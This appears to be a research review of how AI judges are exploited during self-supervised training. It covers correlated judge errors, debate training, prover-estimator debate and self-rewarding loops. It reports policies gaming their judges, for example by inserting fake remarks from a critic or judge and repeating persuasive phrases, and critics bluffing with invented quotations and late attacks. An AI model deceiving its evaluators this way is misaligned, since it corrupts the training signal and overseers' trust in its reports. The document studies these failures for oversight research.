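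Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a real panel adds. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi},$$

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ the average correlation between their errors. Here φ̄ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1/0.391, or 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would almost never have been. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time.

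Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets, and on all three the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel. These tasks involve ambiguous sentences on which people themselves disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But studies of other tasks found similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a ten-judge panel is worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

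Panels help in some settings. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among different models was the best way to choose one of 12 finished answers on every benchmark where scores weren't already near the maximum, excluding methods that used the correct answer. The paper attributes this to the models making different errors. But the 12 answers came from one strong model that hadn't been trained against the jury, so nothing had pushed them towards the mistakes that the jurors shared.

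### Whether models' mistakes are becoming more alike

Evidence suggests that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, which would make panels and outside judges less useful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a set of 349 open models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

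More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. According to the regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to the first set, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both are wrong. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would be about 74%. On the larger set, the same calculation gives a smaller rise, from about 40% to 45%.

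Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where c_obs is how often the models agree and c_exp how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, chance agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and κ rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

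Faulty answer keys might explain some of the overlap in models' errors. If the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the correct option, and researchers will count this as a shared mistake. As models improve, such cases make up a growing share of their apparent errors. But faulty keys can't explain all of the overlap, since models also make similar errors on forecasting questions, which have no answer key. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in forecasting events had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

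#### Judges and their own families

A judge from the policy's own family seems to be a particularly bad choice, and more so for capable models. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models answer questions on nine tasks and judge one another's answers. Among 21 post-trained models, those that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Judges also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, whichever family those models belonged to.

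This may partly reflect which mistakes are left. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, but in only 1 to 2% of answers from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. When a Qwen3 answer contains a mistake, the model has often already checked its work once and missed it, so it isn't surprising that a second check by the same model misses it too. For self-supervised improvement, the explanation matters less than the fact that a model's ability to catch its own mistakes didn't grow along with its ability to solve problems.

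Judges also tend to prefer writing from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families compare answers they had not written themselves. An answer received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of its own family than from the others. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

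Other studies find less favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to judges being unsure which answer is better. *Play Favorites* (2025) finds no family bias in Llama or Mistral models. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, while a Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own family.

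General favouritism probably harms leaderboards more than training. GRPO only compares answers written by the same policy, so if the judge gives them all the same bonus, it has no effect. Training suffers when the judge overlooks specific mistakes that the policy makes. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) measured something close to this and found that stronger models were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong and the alternative was right. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency.

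### A judge that answers first

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accept only if the two match. The judge can see the policy's answer throughout. The Qwen3-4B judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on a sample of 128 problems when it was only told to solve the problem first and to reject when uncertain. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer.

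In a sample of that size, 1.2% is about one answer, but a larger test supports the result. The judge worked out its own answer to all 1,319 problems without seeing the policy's answers. It then compared the two sets and accepted about 1% of the policy's wrong answers and 97% of its correct ones.

The method works because a persuasive wrong answer no longer helps the policy. If the judge reaches its own answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

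$$\mathrm{FPR} \le 1 - s,$$

where s is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of the problems, which puts the limit near 7%. The actual rate was lower because two models that both fail often give different wrong answers.

Some of the improvement may come from letting the judge reason for longer, though Zhou attributes all of it to the judge's independence. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens. In the experiments with Gemma, the judge that solved each problem before judging could write up to 2,048 and had reasoning switched on. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 21% of problems as a restricted policy but committed to the right answer 97% of the time as a judge, so it can't have had the same restrictions in both roles.

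The remedy also worked when Zhou used it as the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The remedy prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy at maths again stayed flat.

#### Where the remedy fails

The judge needs an answer it can compare with the policy's, which is simple when the answer is a number but not when it is an essay or a research plan. The judge must also be able to solve the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having judges of several sizes choose the best of 16 programs. Writing its own solution first cut an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap between approval and accuracy from 38 points to 23, but for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64.

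*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) shows that a leading model can have the same problem. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short programs, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. In each of 12 rounds, the two programs with the best combined score from the judge and a set of visible tests became the starting point for the next eight. Gozel counted how many of the 96 programs scored well but failed hidden tests.

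One task was to merge overlapping intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs fooled the ordinary judge. The winning program wrongly joined 1–2 with 3–4, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for its perfect score. When the judge had to solve the task first, no program fooled it. The other task was to interpret written durations, and the judge's own solution to it was wrong. Making the judge solve this task first raised the number of programs that fooled it from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one run, the programs ended up exactly as correct as the judge's faulty solution.

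Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, did better on the intervals task. It solved the task in all three attempts, while Opus 4.8 solved it in one of three. Only 4 of 96 programs fooled Haiku, even without the remedy. Gozel therefore suggests asking a candidate judge to solve the tasks before relying on it, which costs pennies but requires tests that the judge hasn't seen. The study is small, with four tasks, two of which were too easy to show any effect. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

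Requiring the judge to solve the problem also gives up an advantage, since checking a solution is often easier than producing one. A judge that accepts only its own answers will reject every correct solution to a problem it can't solve. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that models grading against a false solution sometimes gave correct student answers almost no marks.

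### What changes as models improve

Zhou's runs with models of different sizes come close to measuring E(c, c), because the same model was both policy and judge. With reasoning switched off, the gap after training was 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 61 for the 4-billion, 62 for the 8-billion and 53 for the 14-billion. The largest model had the smallest gap, but it also gave the fewest wrong answers. The fooled fraction was about 0.69, 0.88 and 0.73 for the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, with no sign of a decline with size.

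Zhou's results are less encouraging than Wang's, which suggested that a 7-billion-parameter policy would fool a judge of its own size to a depth of only about 0.4. The two experiments used different training methods and generations of Qwen, and Wang's policies could write out their reasoning, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But Zhou's figures don't support the idea that a judge gets harder for a policy of its own size to fool as both get larger.

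On a fixed task, the possible damage from exploitation still shrinks as models improve. If a policy gets 95% of its answers right, the judge can wrongly accept at most 5% of its answers, however poor the judge is. But developers have little reason to keep training on problems that a policy has nearly mastered. Suppose each new generation trains on problems of which it can solve 40% at the start. The limit is then 60% every time, and the damage depends on how many of the wrong answers the judge accepts.

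Because of the handicap Zhou imposed, the size of the main result is a poor guide to ordinary training, but low accuracy also occurs without the handicap. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, solved about 30% of recent programming problems and accepted 44.5% of its own wrong programs before any training. When Zhou had it pick the best of 16 of its own programs, the gap grew from 20 points to 59, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A panel of three judges unanimously accepted only 16% of the wrong programs. This was much better than the panel did on the trained policy's maths answers, but still 2.4 times the rate expected if the judges' mistakes were independent.

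Difficult problems don't always produce a large gap. On hard competition-style maths, Qwen3-4B solved 64% with normal reasoning, and its approval exceeded its accuracy by only 9 points out of a possible 36. This gap was measured before any training against the judge, and Zhou didn't report how training would change it. The programming result also came from choosing among finished programs, so it isn't known how large a gap full training produces on hard tasks with reasoning switched on.

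The remedy is weakest on these hard problems as well. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems while its handicapped policy solved about 20%, an advantage that a model judging itself would not normally have. Suppose instead that judge and policy each solve 40% of a new set of problems, and that the judge solves only 20% of those the policy gets wrong, because the same ones are hard for both. The false-positive rate could then be as high as 80%. If the judge gives the same wrong answer as the policy in 30% of the cases where both fail, it accepts 24% of the policy's mistakes, twenty times the rate in Zhou's test. The trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found would raise that 30% as models improve.

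## Whether the policy's growing ability can help the judge

On problems that both the judge and the policy find hard, the judge needs help from a model at least as capable as the policy. A developer always has one, because a copy of the policy can criticise the policy's answers. If training rewards the copy for persuading the judge that an answer is wrong, the judge's assistant becomes more capable whenever the policy does. The amount of exploitation could then stay the same from one generation of models to the next, even if policies on their own learn to exploit judges faster than judges learn to detect it.

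A more capable policy can be a better critic, but it also writes answers that are harder to criticise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues that found both effects in larger models. A critic copied from the policy may also share its blind spots, since Lu and colleagues found that better problem-solvers accepted more of their own wrong answers. The critic will keep helping only if it gets better at finding faults at least as fast as the faults become harder to find, and if the judge can use what it finds.

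### From the first proposal to a training method

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other in front of a human judge. It showed that a judge with limited time could in theory settle any question in PSPACE if both sides argued perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

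The judge can evaluate a large argument because a debate examines only a small part of it. Suppose an answer rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The lowest level contains a million claims, too many for anyone to check. But if the answer is wrong, at least one of the first ten claims must be false, and so must at least one of the ten beneath it. An opponent who picks a false claim at each level needs only six choices to reach a small claim that the judge can check.

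Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) later trained models to debate questions about short stories, and let the judge see only the passages that the debaters quoted (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, one of the researchers reports that debate was the only method they tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

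The case for debate depends on this trend, which agrees with the slopes that Engels and colleagues measured in untrained debaters. But debate may have helped partly by giving the judge evidence it would otherwise have lacked. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier experiments debate helped less when the judge could read the whole passage. The researchers also assigned the answers that the debaters argued for, so the experiment couldn't show whether training on debates improves a policy's own answers.

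In August 2026, Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model's verdicts supply the reward.) One policy played two roles under different prompts. The solver wrote a solution to a maths problem, ending in a final answer. The critic read the problem and the written solution, then wrote a short critique. Each reasoned in private before writing. In a longer version of the game, the solver then wrote a rebuttal. The judge read everything except the private reasoning and decided whether the solver's original answer was correct.

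The researchers sampled the judge's verdict eight times and rewarded the solver and the critic according to the share of votes each received. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25, so one could gain only when the other lost. Training in either role updated the same weights.

After training, the developer keeps only the policy's ability to write the first solution. According to the team's post about the paper, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic may even lie as long as the pressure leads to better solutions, much as a defence lawyer argues regardless of guilt.

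### What the critic changed

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and didn't see the correct answers. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the problems kept out of training. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

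To track how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, a is the share of answers that are correct, and p is the share that the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness scores 0.

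Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.61. If the policy then learns to persuade the judge to accept 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.20. Accuracy falls only from 84% to 72%, because most answers are correct and a judge that accepts nearly everything is usually right. The MCC also falls when a judge starts to reject correct answers, which the false-positive rate does not measure. This matters once a critic can also mislead the judge.

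Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. The policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers instead rewarded the policy for matching the correct answers. The critic closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the first and last results, which the researchers report as 45%.

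That percentage is uncertain because it depends on a single run with the correct answers, compared with three runs without a critic and four with one. If the true peak in that single run was about 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the critic would have recovered roughly two thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate reached the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent.

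The lasting accuracy is more useful than the two extra points. A developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that holds its accuracy removes the need to stop training at the right moment.

The policy trained without a critic learned blatant tricks, such as inserting comments into its solutions as if the judge or a critic had written them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

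In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9, and she types whichever is on top when she has time. By lunch she has typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which she could type the remaining letters. The policy's solution counted only orders in which letter 9 came first after lunch. That gave one order for each set of letters from 1 to 7 that might be left, or 2⁷ = 128. But she may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the remaining letters. If k of the first seven letters are left, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the total is 704. The judge accepted 128 after reading a solution that included remarks that a critic couldn't find any flaws and that the judge found the logic good.

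With a critic, these tricks didn't appear, although the solver still took shortcuts. Some of the critiques worked as intended. In one problem, the solver minimised an expression by assuming that a cubic equation had three positive roots at a certain value. The critic pointed out in a few sentences that the equation had only one real root there, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

Two simpler changes to the judging made the results worse. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster. When the policy had to write its solutions in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and fell sooner.

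The critic, which assists the judge, also stopped improving early, so it learned along with the policy for only a fairly short time. The researchers had solvers from each stage of training play against critics from slightly earlier and later stages. Later critics beat earlier ones only during roughly the first quarter of training, and solvers stopped making clear progress after about 40% of it. The researchers don't know why accuracy stalled below the level that the correct answers made possible.

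### When the critic exploits the judge

Rewarding a critic for persuasion gives it, as well as the solver, a reason to exploit the judge. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. If the judge rejects every solution, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

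The researchers fixed this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for exceeding them. The critic still used bold type and capitals and called flaws catastrophic. The standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end. A prompt to argue against every solution led to the same behaviour. Kenton and colleagues think that current models will exploit the judge in debate training unless something restricts them.

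A limit of 150 words may be too short to explain a subtle error. It also makes the result harder to extrapolate to more capable models, because a more capable critic might fit a more effective deception into 150 words, and a more capable solver might make errors that take 500 words to expose.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem in a similar experiment. Their solver and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The solver became more accurate during training, and with this judge it did better than a solver trained without a critic. But in the four-turn version of the game, the judge's verdicts got much worse after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and then attack it harshly in its last, when the solver could no longer reply.

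The solver's accuracy can rise even as the judge's verdicts get worse, because mistaken rejections harm training less than mistaken acceptances do. Suppose again that 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge misled by the critic accepts 20 of those and one of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.28, not much better than the 0.20 of the judge that accepted 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. But a correct answer receives 0.25 more reward on average than a wrong one under the first judge, and only 0.09 more under the second. Correct answers are still rewarded, though rarely, so the solver keeps learning until the critic wins nearly every time.

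Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems that Wells and colleagues used, and it judged solutions almost perfectly. Wells and colleagues had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, and Kenton and colleagues believe they did this to leave room for improvement. A critic has few real errors to find on such problems, so it can win more debates only by inventing errors. The Gemini policy had harder problems and more to learn in both roles.

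The word limit probably mattered at least as much. A limit of 768 tokens allows several hundred words, and the Gemini critic also took over when its length was unrestricted. Speaking last can't explain the difference alone, because the Gemini critic also spoke last in the main experiment. The judge's weakness can't either, because the same deterioration appeared, more slowly and less severely, when Wells and colleagues used the Qwen model itself as the judge. Both studies therefore suggest that a better judge delays exploitation by the critic but doesn't prevent it, which is also the case when the policy trains alone.

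### Whether the judge can use the help

A critic may detect an error and still fail to convince the judge. To test this, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing them.

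Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which a critic helps, without training any of the models. A stronger model solved programming problems or grid puzzles, a second copy said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model of the same family judged the answer. In a post with added maths problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers compare this with letting the solver argue its case alone:

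| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +13.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | +6.3 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Maths | +5.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Maths | +2.3 points |
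| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.7 points |

The last three changes are within the margin of error. In the first three pairings, the critic helped mainly by reducing how often the judge accepted wrong answers. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points, without many more mistaken rejections.

In the programming and puzzle tests, the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. On programming, gpt-oss-20B as judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. Being better at checking answers than at producing them isn't enough, because this was true of all the models, including those in pairings where the critic didn't help.

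Even the more capable judges relied heavily on the critic. On programming, Qwen3.5-35B had a recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of this drop must come from problem difficulty, because critics tend to be wrong about hard problems. But the researchers suspect that judges often just approve the critic's verdict. That works with an honest critic like this one, which could agree with a correct solution and was not rewarded for winning. A critic trained to win would exploit such a judge.

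The first condition also limits what debate can do for self-supervised improvement. If the judge is a copy of the current policy, a critic of the same ability can add little that the judge couldn't work out itself. A critic should help more when the previous generation judges the next one, which is how Google DeepMind expects developers to use the method. The relevant exploitation is then E(c, c′), where c′ is the ability of the previous generation.

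A wider gap between the policy and the judge seems to make the judge easier to mislead, but also makes extra debate more useful. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With only a critique, this judge deteriorated much more than the standard one. Adding a rebuttal raised the policy's accuracy to nearly what it reached under the standard judge with a critique alone. In preliminary tests, rebuttals made no difference to the standard judge, and Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference to their judges either.

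The debates got worse under the weakened judge. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver answered in capitals and accused the critic of misconduct. The extra round improved the solver's first answers, but both players had learned to bluff, so it isn't clear that more rounds would keep helping.

#### Does the critic need to improve?

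The hope that the judge will get more help as the threat grows assumes that a better critic is more useful to the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this assumption without any training. For each of 28 programming, formal-proof and puzzle problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted whichever of several solutions a weaker judge rated highest, and the critic submitted whichever of several critiques lowered that rating most.

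On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. Showing the judge a single ordinary critique of each solution prevented the drop, but choosing the most damaging of ten critiques brought no measurable further gain. The rebuttals raised accuracy on programming and puzzles and lowered it on formal proofs. Choosing the best rebuttal made no measurable difference.

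This conflicts with Kenton and colleagues' training results, in which frozen critics did no better than no critic. They conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. The results may differ because choosing the best of ten solutions puts much less pressure on a fixed critic than training does. Neither result is firm, since the frozen-critic runs were preliminary and Arcadia Alignment says its method couldn't have detected a small benefit.

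### Arguments too tangled to expose

Even a judge that nobody can bluff might reward a false argument if the critic can't find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem, which they called obfuscated arguments, in debates between people about physics (*Debate update*, 2020). A dishonest debater could often build an argument in which both sides knew the conclusion was wrong but neither knew which step was at fault.

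Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Mathematicians can prove that it is a product of smaller primes, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and concludes that it has none. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number, which is beyond any known method. So the opponent can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound proof.

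Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the two arguments look so different. The arguments about physics were harder to tell apart. To build one, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim the same way, and so on. Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough plausible false claims to support almost anything.

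If an argument has 10,000 steps and one flaw, checking 100 steps at random finds the flaw only 1% of the time. Otherwise, the judge sees 100 sound steps, as it would in a correct argument. In the debate with a million claims, the opponent could reach the false one in six choices only because it could tell which part contained it each time.

Even if the critic's ability keeps pace with the policy's, that may not be enough, because the critic has to find the flaw in an argument, while the policy can be rewarded for the argument without knowing where the flaw is. If more capable policies write longer and more intricate arguments, flaws could become harder to find faster than critics get better at finding them. The tricks seen in training so far were much cruder than such arguments, but the competition problems had short solutions that a critic could read in full.

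#### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

The main reply changes what the critic has to do. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced a debate in which one model, the prover, breaks its argument into claims, and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

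In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give each of the two claims a probability of about 50%, which is too low to support the conclusion. To win, the prover would have to show which claim should have a higher probability, which it can't do without factoring the number. If neither side can find the flaw, the estimator now wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover. The growing-critic idea needs this kind of guarantee, because a copy of the policy would have roughly the computing power required.

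However, the method rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all be true is unstable. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99.9%, and errors are independent, the conclusion is only 37% likely. The same small doubts would barely affect an argument that needs only a majority of 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. Software with many overlapping tests might therefore pass, while a long proof might fail unless the prover found a more robust way to present it.

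A policy trained with this method may therefore come to avoid problems whose only known solutions are long chains of reasoning.

A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by a wrong definition of stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and Chen, 2026) describes a newer method for the same class of problems. It makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the earlier method the estimator's winning strategy depends on what the prover has already learned to do. The paper also proves that no method can do better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box it can only query, so further progress on unstable arguments will need a different kind of method.

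These proofs assume that the judge answers the smallest questions reliably. The judges in the training experiments failed at this when they were persuaded by capital letters or invented quotations. The theory addresses arguments too complicated for an honest critic, but the main problem in the experiments was that critics found it easier to bluff. Neither Google DeepMind nor Wells and colleagues trained models with the prover-estimator method, so whether it also discourages bluffing is untested.

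### What would show that the advantage lasts

Kenton and colleagues used one policy and two versions of one judge, so their results can't show a trend. To look for one, researchers could take at least four successive generations of a model and train each one after the first against its predecessor as a frozen judge, both with and without a copy of the policy as critic. The problems would have to get harder with each generation, so that every policy started out solving the same share of them, say 40%. The researchers would then compare how much of its MCC each judge had lost once the policy had moved a set distance from its starting point.

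If that loss grew from generation to generation without a critic but stayed level or shrank with one, the critic would be keeping up with the policy's growing ability to exploit the judge. A third set of runs, with the critic frozen at the first generation, would show whether the critic's improvement was responsible. If the old critic worked equally well, the benefit would come from having any second opinion, and there would be less reason to expect it to last through larger gains in the policy's ability.

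The rules of the debate would have to stay the same throughout. Google DeepMind's researchers used correct answers to see when the critic had taken over and a word limit was needed. If every generation needed a new limit, a developer without those answers wouldn't know when to change it. For tasks such as essays or open-ended research, the team suggests using a more powerful judge in place of the correct answers. But the policies that fooled gpt-oss-120b with invented rules and refusals show how a weakness shared by both judges could be mistaken for success, so a first test across generations would be more convincing on problems with known answers.

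## Whether self-supervised improvement stays stable over many rounds

Most of the experiments so far followed a single training run. Self-supervised improvement involves many runs in sequence, which gives policies more chances to exploit a weak judge and developers more chances to repair it. The outcome depends largely on how the judge changes between rounds.

In a frozen-judge loop, every round uses the same judge. The policy either stalls once it has learned every distinction the judge can draw, as Tufa Labs suspected happened on the integration exam, or goes on to exploit the judge. In a self-judging loop, the judge is the current policy, so every update to the policy also changes the judge. The judge may become more capable, but it may also come to accept whatever the policy has learned to write. In a retrained-judge loop, the developer retrains the judge between rounds on the latest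 policy's answers. Improvement can then continue for longer, but only if the developer can label those answers correctly.

### A simple model of damage and repair

The following model is an illustration, not a result from any study. Let f be the judge's false-positive rate at the start of a round. During the round, optimisation turns a share λ of the wrong answers that the judge would have rejected into ones that it accepts. Repairs to the judge reverse a share μ of the mistaken acceptances that existed at the start. The rate at the start of the next round is then

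$$f' = f + \lambda(1-f) - \mu f,$$

and it settles where the two changes cancel out:

$$f^* = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}.$$

If λ is 0.3 and μ is 0.1, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts settles at 75%. A judge that starts at 20% would reach 42% after one round, 55% after two and 63% after three. If λ is 0.1 and μ is 0.3, the same judge would rise only to 25%. With no repair (μ = 0), the judge would eventually accept every wrong answer.

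The limit depends only on the ratio of μ to λ, so if both grow equally fast as models improve, the judge's error rate stays the same. If λ grows by half with each generation while μ doubles, a limit of 75% falls to 69% after one generation and 63% after two. If instead λ doubles while μ grows by half, a limit of 25% rises to 31% and then 37%.

The model treats λ as constant, although a policy can discover an exploit suddenly. It omits correct answers, so a repair that makes the judge reject everything would count as a success. It also leaves out how often the policy is wrong, which limits the harm a lenient judge can do. Finally, it assumes that developers can identify the judge's mistakes and that repairing the judge undoes the damage to the policy, but either assumption could be wrong.

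### Models that judge themselves

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of the self-judging loop. One model wrote several answers to each request, scored them, and learned to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) write in *J-Zero* that this approach can work but may reinforce the judge's biases, because the judge produces the labels.

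More recent experiments ran the loop long enough for it to fail. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base solve GSM8K problems, then asked the same model, with its current weights, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when the researchers rewarded correct answers. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge worked about as well as using the changing model.

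When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy's reasoning became full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Adding three frozen judges from other model families and averaging the four verdicts made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. Self-judging would have looked stable if the observations had ended at 90%.

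When Rentschler and Roberts then showed the judge the correct answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. It declined only slightly when they reduced the share to 1%, which is about 75 problems in a dataset the size of GSM8K.

They suggest that the labelled problems anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithmic reward may also explain why so few labels were enough. On an unlabelled problem, raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the policy's reward by only about 0.1. On a labelled problem, a wrong answer might get a probability of 0.001, which would lower the reward by 6.9. One labelled problem could then offset the gains from persuasion on about 70 unlabelled ones. If the judge returned only 1 or 0, a labelled problem would count no more than any other, so labelling 1% of problems might not be enough.

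#### Learning from the majority answer

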